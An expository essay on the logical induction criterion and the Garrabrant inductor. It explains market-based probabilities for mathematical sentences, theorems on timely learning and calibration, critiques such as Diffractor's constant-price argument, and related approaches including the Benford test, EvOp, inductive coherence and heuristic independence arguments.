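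When the seller's 2-dollar copy has also run out, he has a quarter of his original weight, and the price is 4/5. After the 3-dollar copy runs out, the price is 8/9, then 16/17, and so on towards 1. Each step eventually takes about twice as long as the one before, because the seller loses less per day as his weight falls and the price rises.

If the list had included "not φ" instead, the buyer's copies would have run out in the same way, and the price would have fallen to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. If neither had ever appeared, both traders would have lost copies at the same rate, and the price would have stayed at 1/2.

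The budgeter limits a trader's risk based on the trader's net worth across all the sentences it has traded. A trader that has made money on sentences that are now theorems can risk more on an unsettled sentence. Its success with one sentence can therefore affect the price of another before that other sentence is proved or disproved.

An earlier draft of the theory used logic more directly. According to *Market Logic I*, it let traders exchange equal amounts of a sentence S and "not S" for cash from the market maker. If S costs 50 cents and "not S" costs 45, a trader can buy one share of each for 95 cents and exchange the pair for a dollar. Similar rules can cover "and" and "or". The published version doesn't need these exchanges because traders can bet on any combination of sentences, and the budgeter values their holdings only in plausible worlds.

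### Running time and the speed of convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm for clear proofs rather than speed. They don't give a running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists the traders and the rational numbers.

The search for prices alone makes the algorithm too slow to be practical. If the firm deals in 20 sentences and the market maker needs each price to the nearest tenth of a cent, there are about 10^60 possible lists of prices. Testing one list can require checking about a million combinations of truth values. The budgeter makes each test even slower, because the formula for a trader's order has to include the trader's potential loss in every relevant plausible world.

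A better search could reduce this computation, though Garrabrant and colleagues expect a general trade-off between how long a logical inductor spends on each day's prices and how many days the prices take to settle. They also prove that, for a theory such as PA and any implementation, no computable function can take any theorem φ and any margin ε and give a day after which the price of φ always stays above 1 − ε.

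If such a function existed, a program could use it to decide whether any given sentence φ is provable in PA by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ, and the other looks for a day on which the price of φ is below the level that the function guarantees for theorems. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ isn't provable, its limit probability is less than 1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough ε. Either way, one search ends with the right answer. But no program can decide provability in PA for every sentence, so no such function exists.

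The price of an unprovable sentence cannot go to 1, because another trader could then exploit the market. He could sell one share at 50 cents or more, another at 75 or more, another at 87.5 or more, and so on, risking at most 1 dollar in total. Some plausible world always makes the sentence false, and there he would gain at least 50 cents on every share, so his possible gains would have no limit.

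The algorithm's limit on each trader's winnings doesn't solve this problem. A trader who buys φ can be sure of a profit only once φ is on the list of theorems, and no program can compute from φ alone how long that might take.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". This seems right, and the slow search is only part of the reason. Even with unlimited computing power for each day's prices, nobody could say in general how many days to wait before relying on the price of a particular sentence.

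### Implementations and variants

A small Python implementation from 2022 includes the market maker's search and the budgeter, but not the enumeration of all traders. Instead, the user adds one trader at each update. In one demonstration, a trader buys a share of "Socrates is a man" whenever it costs less than 80 cents, but the order shrinks to zero as the price nears 80 cents. The program finds a price at which the trader doesn't trade.

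This lets the user watch the parts of the algorithm at work, but the program protects its prices only against the traders that the user supplies. If none of those traders exploits a pattern, nothing pushes the prices to reflect it. The full algorithm avoids this by eventually admitting every efficient trader, which is one reason nobody can use it in practice.

Another idea is to keep the market but concentrate it on one question. *Variations of the Garrabrant inductor* proposes running the traders first on a chosen sentence φ, and later on other sentences, picked with probability proportional to how much their prices influence the price of φ. This might let a reasoner interested in Goldbach's conjecture use more of her computation on related sentences. But the paper gives no evidence that the proposal works in practice, and its author expects it would be hard to prove that it settles φ any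 faster.

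## Learning a pattern in one sequence of sentences

A logical inductor's price for a theorem converges to 1, but so does that of a program that gives every sentence 0 until it finds a proof. The advantage of a logical inductor is that it can learn to give theorems high prices before they are proved. If a trader can generate an infinite sequence of theorems, he can profit by buying them whenever they are cheap, so the market can't keep them cheap forever. Garrabrant and colleagues turn this idea into theorems about infinite sequences of sentences.

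The main example is a slow computer program, prg, which takes a number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory Γ cannot prove that it does so for every n. For instance, on input n, prg might search all the numbers up to Ackermann(n, n) for one that encodes a proof in PA that 0 = 1. If it finds one, it outputs 3. Otherwise it does some further calculation and outputs 0, 1 or 2. Since PA is consistent, prg never outputs 3, but PA could prove this only if it could also prove G, the sentence that PA is consistent, and it cannot. For any particular n, PA does prove "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", if only by reproducing the program's whole run.

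### Sentences against days

A sequence of sentences is *efficiently computable* if a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. The program does not have to prove the sentence. For example, writing "prg(5) is 0, 1 or 2" requires writing the text of prg and the number 5, which takes far less time than running prg on 5. So the sentences "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, form an efficiently computable sequence, even though most of the calculations would take too long for anyone to run.

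Imagine a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, and a price in each cell. With made-up prices, part of it might look like this:

| | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | **0** | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentence 10 | 0 | **0.40** | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Sentence 100 | 0 | 0.30 | **0.85** | 0.98 |
| Sentence 1,000 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | **0.97** |

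Garrabrant and colleagues check the nth sentence, φ_n, on the nth day, which corresponds to the diagonal of the table. Let p_n be the probability that φ_n ought to have. The market assigns these probabilities *in a timely manner* if the error |P_n(φ_n) − p_n| goes to zero, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a day N after which the error stays below ε. In the table every p_n is 1, and the errors on the diagonal are 1, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.03. The definition doesn't limit how late N can be.

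The diagonal is a somewhat arbitrary place to look. If a sequence is efficiently computable, so are the sequences of its odd-numbered and even-numbered members. A market that learns every efficiently computable sequence in a timely manner therefore learns two sentences of the original sequence per day. By the same reasoning, it has sentence n² nearly right on day n.

A short forum note, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, sketches a proof that even traders with exponential time cannot exploit the prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4,294,967,296 and so on (day 2^(2^n) for each n). A logical inductor read only on those days therefore learns patterns that take exponential time to write down.

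### Believing theorems before their proofs

The basic result is *provability induction*. If every sentence in an efficiently computable sequence is a theorem of Γ, then the probability that a logical inductor assigns to φ_n on day n goes to 1. If every sentence is refutable, this probability goes to 0.

To see why, suppose that every φ_n is a theorem, but that on infinitely many days n the price of φ_n is below 90 cents. A trader could do the following:

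1. He waits for a day n on which φ_n costs less than 90 cents, and buys one share of it.
2. He buys nothing more until the list of theorems makes φ_n true in every plausible world. Since φ_n is a theorem, that day will come.
3. His share is now worth 1 dollar in every plausible world, so he has gained at least 10 cents. He goes back to step 1.

He never holds more than one unsettled share, so he is never down by more than 90 cents. His gains grow without limit, and he exploits the market. The same argument works for any other margin, so the price has to approach 1.

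The full proof adds two refinements. First, the trader's order must vary continuously with the price, so he buys a whole share at 90 cents or less and steadily smaller fractions as the price rises to 95. Second, he must find out in polynomial time whether φ_n is settled, but the check may be slow. He therefore lets it run for n steps on each day n and treats the sentence as unsettled until the check succeeds, which can delay him without costing him money.

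The price of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" on day n therefore goes to 1, though this doesn't determine the price of "prg(n) is 0". If the deductive process doesn't finish running prg on n until day f(n), the market is f(n) − n days ahead of it, and this lead can grow as fast as f. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy begins to trust the new ones, even when he is far from being able to prove them.

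The trader in this argument can be extremely slow. Suppose that the proof of φ_1 arrives on day 1, the proof of φ_2 on day 10, the proof of φ_3 on day 100, and so on. If he buys φ_2 on day 2, he has to wait until day 10 to buy again. He then buys φ_10, which is proved on day 1,000,000,000. On that day he buys the billionth sentence, which is proved on a day whose number has a billion digits. By then he has made three purchases and may have gained only 30 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they chose their traders to make their own proofs easy and that a cleverer trader would profit sooner.

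### Before and after the nth day

A second theorem, *persistence of knowledge*, shows that, for large enough n, a logical inductor that believes φ_n on day n will not doubt it again later. Suppose that a program can compute p_n in polynomial time, and that the difference between p_n and the limit probability of φ_n goes to zero as n grows. Then the largest error in the price of φ_n on any day from n onwards also goes to zero. The table shows these days in the cells on the diagonal and to its right, where the largest error is 0.60 for sentence 10, 0.15 for sentence 100 and 0.03 for sentence 1,000.

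Neither theorem helps with the claim that the digit of π at position Ackermann(n, n) is a 7. Each of these claims is decidable, so its price ends at $0 or $1, but as far as anyone knows there is no quick way to tell which. Suppose that the price of every such claim spends some time at 10 cents before the digit is known. Then the nth claim's price on day n must approach 10 cents as n grows. If the market kept pricing these claims at 4 cents on day n, a trader could buy them then and sell them later at 10, without waiting for anyone to calculate the digits. If it kept pricing them at 20 cents, the trader could sell them first and buy them back later.

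Garrabrant and colleagues call this *preemptive learning*. In symbols, half of the theorem states that

lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf sup_{m ≥ n} P_m(φ_n),

where both lower limits are taken as n grows. The right-hand side is, roughly, the highest level that the price of every late sentence in the sequence reaches at some time on or after day n. The price on day n can't keep falling short of that level. The other half makes the matching claim about levels to which the price always falls. So if a logical inductor is going to learn a pattern at all, it learns it in a timely manner. But the theorem doesn't show that the price of a claim about π will ever spend time at 10 cents, and for that one has to look at how often such claims are true.

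### Patterns that are only statistical

The digits of π can look random only to someone who lacks the time to compute them. Garrabrant and colleagues define this kind of randomness using selection rules. A rule picks out infinitely many members of a sequence of decidable sentences, and may give each one a weight between 0 and 1. It must run in polynomial time, and it may use the market's prices as long as it depends on them continuously. The sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, under every such rule, the weighted fraction of true sentences among those picked approaches p. No efficient rule can then find a part of the sequence where true sentences are more common than elsewhere.

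If an efficiently computable sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of φ_n on day n goes to p. Suppose that one in ten of the claims about π is true but the market keeps pricing them at 7 cents. A trader buys a share whenever the price is that low, again holding at most one unsettled share at a time. His purchases follow an efficient rule, so in the long run a tenth of them are true. A thousand shares cost him 70 dollars and pay about 100. Provability induction is the special case in which p is 1, since any selection from a sequence of theorems contains only theorems.

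The figure of 10% assumes that the digits of π at these positions are pseudorandom, which nobody has shown. Whether a sequence counts as pseudorandom depends on the market as well as on the sentences. Another forum note, *the set of logical inductors is not convex*, gives an example with a logical inductor P and sentences χ_n about P's own prices. As explained earlier, P's price for χ_n on day n goes to 50 cents. The note then builds a second logical inductor whose traders have enough time to compute P's prices, and this market's price for χ_n on day n approaches the sentence's truth value, 1 or 0.

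Their average is not a logical inductor. Its prices are near 75 cents for the true sentences and near 25 cents for the false ones, so a trader can buy the higher-priced sentences, sell the lower-priced ones, and gain about 25 cents on each trade.

### Calibration and the growing clusters

A forecaster is *well calibrated* if about 80% of the claims to which she gives a probability of 80% are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors. Take an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences, and suppose that φ_n costs between 75 and 85 cents on infinitely many days n. If the fraction of true sentences on those days settles down, it settles between 75% and 85%. If it never settles, it still comes back to that range, or as close to it as one likes, again and again. (The theorem softens the edges of the range slightly, because traders have to act continuously.)

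A forecaster can fake calibration by adding claims whose truth she already knows. Suppose she gives 80% to 100 claims and only 70 are true. If she also gives 80% to 50 claims she knows are true, then 120 of the 150 claims are true, which is exactly 80%. A stronger theorem excludes this trick whenever an efficient rule can pick out the added claims. It states that, on the sentences picked by any selection rule of the kind traders can use, the average price minus the fraction that are true can't settle at anything but zero. If she kept adding such claims, the difference on them would settle at −20 percentage points.

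Both theorems allow for a fraction that never settles, and Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence where this happens. The first sentence states that the digit of π at position Ackermann(1, 1) is even. The next 10 sentences all state that the digit at position Ackermann(2, 2) is even, the next 100 are about Ackermann(3, 3), and so on. The sentences in each cluster are therefore all true or all false. If nobody can predict the digits, each sentence should cost 50 cents. But each cluster makes up more than 90% of the sentences up to that point. The fourth, for example, makes up 1,000 of the first 1,111. So at the end of any true cluster, more than 90% of the sentences so far have been true, and at the end of any false one, fewer than 10% have. Someone who gave each sentence a probability of 50% would nearly always look badly calibrated, even though she had done as well as anyone could.

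The sentences in a cluster amount to a single test, so Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the definition of pseudorandomness to consider only *patient* selection rules, which pick a limited number of sentences before the answers to earlier ones can come in. For example, a rule might pick one sentence from each sufficiently late cluster. If the parities really are unpredictable, half of the sentences it picks are true. A stronger version of the theorem then applies, and the price of the nth sentence on day n goes to 50 cents. They also show that if a polynomial-time calculation can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the next one comes up, the average error goes to zero, whether or not the fraction of true sentences settles.

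### What is promised about one conjecture

All these theorems are about what happens as n grows, and changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on the 23rd day. Any one trader's trades that day can change its net worth by only a limited amount, so they can't turn limited gains into unlimited ones.

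The criterion guarantees that the price of Goldbach's conjecture converges. The limit is 1 if the conjecture is provable, 0 if it is refutable, and strictly between 0 and 1 if it is independent. But convergence in the limit does not guarantee a good estimate in the near term, which is what a mathematician who wants to know how likely the conjecture is would need.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply, in effect, that every sentence belongs to many sequences. For example, the claim that a certain slow program outputs 17 on input 32 belongs to the sequences "the program outputs 17 on input n" and "the program outputs n on input 32". They suggest it is also related to the claims "the program outputs more than n on input n". The market has to learn the patterns in all of these sequences, so its price for the original claim should become reasonable, "hopefully" before anyone could check the claim by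 running the program.

The word "hopefully" is needed because the theorems guarantee accuracy only after some unknown day N. The claim is the 32nd member of the first sequence and the 17th of the second, so if N is 1,000 for both, neither theorem guarantees an accurate price for it. Adding more sequences doesn't help, because a logical inductor can have any prices at all on a finite set of sentences and days. The reply gives a reason to expect sensible prices from a logical inductor that nobody has tampered with, but the criterion doesn't require them.

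The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues describe gives a slightly stronger guarantee, because it limits each trader's winnings. Suppose the trader from the proof of provability induction is tenth on its list. He is never down by as much as 2 dollars, so his copy with a 2-dollar budget trades without interference and can gain at most 3 × 2^12 = 12,288 dollars. He gains at least 10 cents per share, so he can buy only about 123,000 underpriced theorems. This limits the number of mistakes he can trade on, but not the number of days on which the market makes them. He has to wait for a proof after each purchase, and the market may misprice any number of sentences while he waits.

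In the discussion below Yuan's article, David Corfield, who has written a book on the philosophy of mathematics, asked about this kind of case. He thought that how mathematicians come to have a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture was among the most interesting questions in the field, and that the theory had little to offer on it. His example was the Poincaré conjecture, which is about three-dimensional shapes. According to the mathematician John Morgan, experts had no common view on whether it was true until William Thurston made it part of a much broader conjecture. Evidence for the broader conjecture then persuaded them that the Poincaré conjecture was true, although the evidence did not bear on it directly.

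Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the five people who proposed the criterion, answered that if mathematicians have some repeatable procedure for making such leaps, then presumably a polynomial-time trader could use it, and the market would have to become at least as accurate as they are. This is a good answer for a procedure that someone applies to conjecture after conjecture, but it doesn't settle what the price of the Poincaré conjecture should have been in 1990, or when the market would have become as accurate as Thurston.

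### Starting from the final probabilities

If all the guarantees concern the long run, one might expect a market to do best by using the limit probabilities P∞ from day 1. As explained earlier, such a market would fail the criterion, because a trader could collect shares in refutable sentences for nothing before their refutations arrive. (Strictly speaking, it would not be a market at all, since no program can compute P∞, but the definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of prices.)

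In the forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor reaches the same conclusion with a different argument, which covers any prices that stay the same every day. If the prices are incoherent, a trader can exploit the inconsistency. If they are coherent, the argument uses a tree of independent sentences. The first level has two sentences, and each sentence splits into two more specific ones at the next level. Level m therefore has 2^m sentences, exactly one of which is true. Their prices add up to 1 dollar, so at least one costs no more than 1/2^m dollars.

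The trader works through the tree, each day selling yesterday's shares and spending 1 dollar on the next sentence. The prices never change, so he gets his dollar back each time and is never down by more than 1 dollar. When he comes to the cheapest sentence on level 10, he can buy at least 1,024 shares. In the plausible worlds where that sentence is true, he is up by at least 1,023 dollars that day. His possible gains grow without limit at deeper levels, so he exploits the market.

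Diffractor's trader pays for all his shares, since P∞ gives a positive price to every independent sentence, so free purchases don't explain this result. The two arguments also give different results if one changes the definition and judges net worth only by worlds consistent with Γ. Shares in refutable sentences would then be worthless from the start, and the trader who collects them for free would gain nothing. Diffractor's trader would still succeed, because each sentence in the tree is true in some consistent world. None of the prices he trades at is 0 or 1, so it is harder to defend the criterion here by saying that the market was too certain before the proof.

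A reply to the post points out a gap in the argument. Some branches of the tree are impossible, because the tree uses statements such as G and "PA with G as an extra axiom is consistent", and the second implies the first. The reply suggests using sentences that refer to themselves instead, but the main result holds without this repair. With m such statements, each implying the one before, m + 1 combinations remain possible. The cheapest combination costs at most 1/(m + 1) dollars, and the trader is up by at least m dollars in the worlds where it holds. The repair matters for the post's further claim that there is a single world in which the trader's gains have no limit. To find this world, one always follows the cheaper of two branches, so the price at least halves at every level.

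Diffractor concludes that the criterion seems too strong and suggests two ways to relax it. The first would count a trader's unlimited gains only if the worlds in which he makes them have positive total probability. The second would require his gains to keep growing within a world, whereas Diffractor's trader is down 1 dollar most of the time, with an occasional huge gain that disappears when he sells.

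According to the reply, constant prices would fail the second version too. A trader buys φ_1, then "φ_1 and φ_2", then "φ_1 and φ_2 and φ_3", and so on, choosing the sentences so that the nth combination costs at most 1/2^n dollars. One share of each then costs him at most 1 dollar in total. In a world where all the sentences are true, each share is worth 1 dollar, so his gains keep growing and never fall. This argument is only a sketch. It doesn't show how to make the trades continuous, though according to the reply this should not be difficult.

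The objection seems right as far as it goes. All of Diffractor's bets are fair by the market's own probabilities. If a sentence costs 1/1,024 dollars and the trader spends 1 dollar on it, he has 1 chance in 1,024 of gaining 1,023 dollars, and otherwise he loses his dollar. Offering him those odds every day does not seem irrational. A logical inductor can defeat him only because its prices move, so he sometimes has to sell for less than he paid.

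Still, constant prices don't help someone who has yet to learn. The limit probabilities for PA already contain the answer to every question that PA can settle, and if the list held the theorems of a theory that contradicts PA, the same prices would stay wrong forever. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues works with any list of theorems because it can change its prices. Even if the criterion were relaxed to allow constant prices, their theorems about timely learning would still hold for every market that meets the present criterion.

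## What is lost when each sentence is learned separately

A logical inductor prices all sentences together in one market. A simpler design would give each sequence of sentences a separate forecaster that learns only from its record on that sequence.

In *separate learning* of this kind, the forecaster for a sequence φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … gives φ_n a probability on day n. It can use any outside data its designer supplies, along with the record of which earlier sentences in its own sequence the deductive process has proved or refuted. Its score depends only on its own probabilities and the truth values of its own sentences. A sentence counts towards the score from the day the deductive process proves or refutes it, so an independent sentence never counts. No forecaster has access to another's probabilities.

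### A signal that reaches only one forecaster

Suppose a signal A is present on half of all days. The sentence φ_n is true on 80% of the days with A and on 20% of the days without it, and nothing else helps to predict it. The forecaster for φ_n has access to A, so it assigns φ_n probability 0.8 when A is present and 0.2 when A is absent.

Another forecaster assigns probabilities to the sentences "not φ_n" without access to A. These sentences are true on 20% of the days with A and 80% of the other days, or 50% overall, so it assigns them probability 0.5 every day.

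| | Price of φ_n | Price of "not φ_n" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present | $0.80 | $0.50 | $1.30 |
| A absent | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.70 |

Both forecasters are well calibrated, but their probabilities never add up to 1. The sums still average 1 because the errors of 0.3 in each direction cancel.

If the two forecasters had to trade at these prices in one market, a trader could profit every day. When the prices add up to 1.30 dollars, he sells one share of each sentence. Exactly one of the two is true, so he owes exactly 1 dollar and keeps 30 cents. When they add up to 70 cents, he buys one share of each and holds a pair worth 1 dollar. He gains 30 cents a day in every plausible world, without waiting for a proof. He doesn't need to know about A, because the sum of the prices tells him what to do. (To keep his orders continuous, he can trade as many shares of each as the sum differs from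 1. This makes it 0.3 shares and 9 cents a day.)

In a market that adjusts to its traders, his selling pushes both prices down on days with A. But if φ_n falls below 80 cents on those days, traders who know about A will buy it, since four out of five such shares pay a dollar. Their buying keeps φ_n near 80 cents, so "not φ_n" has to fall to about 20. On days without A, the same pressures keep φ_n near 20 cents and raise "not φ_n" to about 80. The price of "not φ_n" now follows the signal, although the only person trading in it has never looked at A and got the information from the price of φ_n.

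The designer could also have fixed this by giving both forecasters access to A. The forecaster for "not φ_n" has a squared error of 0.25 a day, compared with 0.16 for the other, so it has room to improve. For sentences that the deductive process eventually settles, separate learning loses only information that one forecaster has and another lacks, and better data can make up for this.

Better data can't help with independent sentences. If Γ neither proves nor disproves any φ_n, the forecasters for φ_n and ¬φ_n are never scored, so both could assign 0.9 forever without a recorded error. The trader would still make 80 cents a day by selling both. Similarly, suppose Γ proves "φ_n or ψ_n" for every n but proves neither disjunct. A forecaster for the disjunctions learns to assign them probability 1 because proofs of them keep arriving, while the forecasters for φ_n and ψ_n can both stay at 0.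 The error is in how the probabilities relate to each other, which scoring each forecaster separately doesn't measure.

### Learning frequencies

Before the logical induction criterion, Scott Garrabrant and several co-authors published three partial solutions. Two of them learn how often the sentences in a sequence are true, and the third learns how sentences are related.

The earliest solution starts from Benford's law, the observation that many naturally occurring lists of numbers contain more numbers beginning with 1 than with any other digit. About 30.1% (log₁₀ 2) of the numbers in such a list begin with 1, and the powers of 3 provably follow the law. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) consider a list of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first two numbers are 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of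 exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Probably nobody will ever know the third number's first digit. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that 0.301 is the only reasonable quick estimate of the probability that this digit is 1.

A program passes the *Benford test* if its probabilities for these claims approach that figure. A programmer could simply write the figure in, so they also define a general version that covers every *irreducible pattern*. This is an easily recognizable set of decidable sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a coin with some fixed bias p. They make "look like" exact. If a program of k bits selects sentences from the set, the fraction of theorems among the first m it selects must differ from p by less than

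c · k · √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant. The bound shrinks about as fast as it can while still admitting real coin tosses.

Their algorithm tries many candidate probabilities for a sentence. It uses short programs that each pick out a set of sentences including this one. A candidate does well if, for every such program Y, there is such a program X for which the fraction of theorems among the sentences that are in both sets is close to the candidate.

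In the example with the signal, 0.5 is a bad candidate for φ_n on a day with A. If Y is the set of sentences φ_n for days with A, then about 80% of the sentences that X and Y share are theorems, whatever X is, as long as they share enough sentences. 0.8 does well because X can be that same set, and then the fraction is about 80% whatever Y is. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues prove that the algorithm's probabilities approach p on every irreducible pattern.

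On the days with A, the sentences "not φ_n" also form an irreducible pattern, with a bias of 0.2. The algorithm therefore gives φ_n and "not φ_n" probabilities that add up to nearly 1, although it never compares them. But this depends on the sentences behaving like coin tosses. If their truth values have no stable frequency, the theorem doesn't apply to either sentence, so it doesn't constrain the sum.

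Independent sentences cause further problems. The algorithm goes through the sentences in both sets in order and stops counting at the first one it can't settle in the time allowed. If the tenth sentence is independent, the count never gets past nine, however many of the later ones are theorems. The algorithm also gives each sentence only one probability and never revises it, so Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues study convergence using the sequence ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on. These probabilities go to 1 if ψ is a theorem, but it isn't clear that they converge if ψ is independent. The paper also leaves open whether any program can both pass the general test and be coherent in the limit.

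*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies EvOp, a program that must learn which forecaster on a list to follow. The results of the forecasters' predictions may arrive after longer and longer delays, or never. When delays are long, the obvious method of following whichever forecaster has the smallest total error so far can fail.

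In the example, forecasters make 1 prediction about the first fair coin, 10 about the second, 100 about the third and so on, all before seeing that coin land. These groups of predictions grow like the clusters of claims about π. A sensible forecaster always gives heads a 50% chance, for a squared error of 1/4 each time. A gambler always gives heads a 100% chance, for a squared error of 0 or 1. If the fourth coin lands heads, the gambler's total error over all 1,111 predictions is at most 111, while the sensible forecaster's is about 278. The next tails puts the gambler far behind, but a later heads will put him ahead again, and this goes on forever.

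EvOp therefore compares two forecasters only on a thinned-out list of predictions. After adding a prediction to the list, it waits for the result before adding another, so each coin counts at most once. If one of the forecasters always gives the true probabilities on some part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions there approach that forecaster's. The proof assumes that the outcomes are random, which mathematical facts aren't. In 2016 the three authors had no satisfactory definition of what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to someone with limited time.

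The theorem applies only if every prediction the forecaster makes eventually gets a result with probability 1, so it doesn't cover independent sentences. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor also see no reason to expect EvOp to respect logical relations. They give the example of two claims about a program. One is that it will halt and output 1, and the other is that it will either run forever or output something else. A good reasoner's probabilities for the two should add up to about 1. If the program runs forever, nobody can find this out by running it, so a forecaster that learns only from finished runs would never get a result for either claim.

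### Learning relations

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, start from the relations instead. They call a program that revises its probabilities daily *inductively coherent* if it meets three conditions for all efficiently computable sequences:

1. The probability of a contradiction goes to 0.
2. If Γ proves that each φ_n implies the next, the probability of φ_n on day n converges.
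3. If Γ proves for every n that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true, their probabilities on day n add up to 1 in the limit.

The proofs may be far too long for anyone to find by day n. The third condition has the most consequences. For example, if ψ_n and χ_n are both contradictions, then φ_n is a theorem and its probability must go to 1.

The condition also covers a provable disjunction "φ_n or ψ_n" whose disjuncts are independent. Exactly one of the sentences "φ_n", "ψ_n but not φ_n" and "neither" is true. Since Γ refutes "neither", the probability of "neither" goes to 0, and the probabilities of the other two add up to 1 in the limit. Applying the condition again shows that "ψ_n but not φ_n" can't stay more probable than ψ_n by any fixed margin. The sum of the probabilities of φ_n and ψ_n therefore can't stay below 1 by any fixed margin, even though Γ proves neither sentence.

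The paper also gives a program that meets the conditions. On day n it draws 2^n random programs and reads each one's output as a list of claims. It takes the programs in order and accepts each one's claims unless they conflict with those it has already accepted. The probability of φ_n is the chance that φ_n ends up among the accepted claims.

The probabilities of φ_n and "not φ_n" add up to nearly 1 because the accepted claims almost always include exactly one of them. There are so many random programs, 2^n, that almost certainly one claims only φ_n and another claims only "not φ_n". The test for conflicts also rejects any set of claims if one short proof shows that the set conflicts with some sentence and another short proof shows that it conflicts with that sentence's negation. Since every accepted set has passed this test, at least one of φ_n and "not φ_n" can still join it, but not both.

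Inductive coherence doesn't require a program to learn frequencies. In the signal example, it rules out the sums of 1.3 and 0.7, but it allows 0.5 and 0.5 every day, or 0.1 for φ_n and 0.9 for "not φ_n", even when A is present. The ten claims about the 10^100th digit of π must have probabilities that add up to about 1, but Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues say they have no reason to expect about 10% for each. They knew that the Benford algorithm could learn such figures, but were unsure how to combine the two approaches.

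### Why one criterion gives both

Rescaling the two forecasts so that they add up to 1 can make an accurate forecast worse. On a day with A, the forecasters give 0.8 for φ_n and 0.5 for the other sentence. Dividing both numbers by 1.3 gives about 0.62 and 0.38, but φ_n is true on 80% of these days, so the original forecast of 0.8 was accurate. Rescaling adjusts both forecasts by the same factor and doesn't determine which forecaster to trust.

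In a logical inductor, the traders' profits and losses determine which price has to change. A trader who bets on how often φ_n is true takes a risk on each share, and can keep trading only if he is right often enough. A trader who bets on the sum of the prices of φ_n and "not φ_n" takes no risk. Both traders are efficiently computable, so the market's prices must not be exploitable by either. If the price of φ_n moved to 62 cents on days with A, the trader who knows the frequency would exploit it. The sum can therefore be right only if the price of "not φ_n" changes instead.

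The criterion doesn't mention frequencies or logical relations. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the theorem about pseudorandom sequences from the ban on exploitation, and with different traders they prove another theorem, *affine coherence*, from the same ban. It covers linear relations between the sentences of efficiently computable sequences. For example, if Γ proves for every n that exactly one of φ_n and ψ_n is true, their prices on day n add up to 1 in the limit. In the table, φ_n is unpredictable apart from the signal A, and G is independent:

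| | φ_n and "not φ_n" on days with A | G and "not G" |
|---|---|---|
| Benford algorithm | approach 0.8 and 0.2 | may never settle |
| EvOp | approach 0.8 and 0.2, if the outcomes are random and some forecaster on its list is right | no guarantee |
| Inductive coherence | add up to 1 in the limit, in any proportion | settle and add up to 1 |
| Logical induction | approach 0.8 and 0.2 | settle and add up to 1 |

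The criterion achieves this, but slowly. The Benford algorithm has an explicit limit on its running time, while a logical inductor must outlast every efficient trader before any of these guarantees applies.

### A good record and a good argument

The complaint so far has been that separate learning uses too few sentences. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, make the opposite complaint about logical induction, that success over many sentences is too little evidence about the one in question.

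The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 2 is also prime. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent events, both would be true with a probability of about 1/(ln N)² for x near N. This predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 (there are four) and infinitely many in total. The events aren't quite independent. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. After similar corrections for other divisors, the estimate is about 30% higher. This argument isn't a proof, but it gives a reason to believe the conjecture, and overturning the argument would take a surprising discovery about primes.

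The argument relies on the *presumption of independence*. If we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we estimate their product by multiplying our estimates for X and Y, and revise the answer if we find a relation. From a sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano, Neyman and Xu guess that they could support more than three quarters of the conjectures this way, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

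A logical inductor wouldn't raise its price for the twin prime conjecture just because someone pointed out this argument. The three authors accept that it could learn to trust such arguments if a trader who used them kept making money. But the market would then be relying on how well similar arguments had done elsewhere. The authors compare this kind of evidence to running a circuit on 1,000 random inputs. Getting 1 every time is strong evidence that the output is nearly always 1, and they even find it more convincing than a heuristic argument. But the test would work equally well on a circuit that someone had scrambled so nobody could understand it, and it doesn't explain why the output is 1.

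Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ shows how much an argument specific to one case can change a probability. One can estimate the chance that the equation has a solution in positive whole numbers by treating "x is a sum of two nth powers" and "x is an nth power" as independent. This gives 2.8% for n = 4 and 0.14% for n = 5. For n = 3 it predicts infinitely many solutions, with about one among numbers up to 100 and two among numbers up to 10,000, but there are none. A formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, so the solutions aren't independent. Closer study shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small ones, the estimated chance of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

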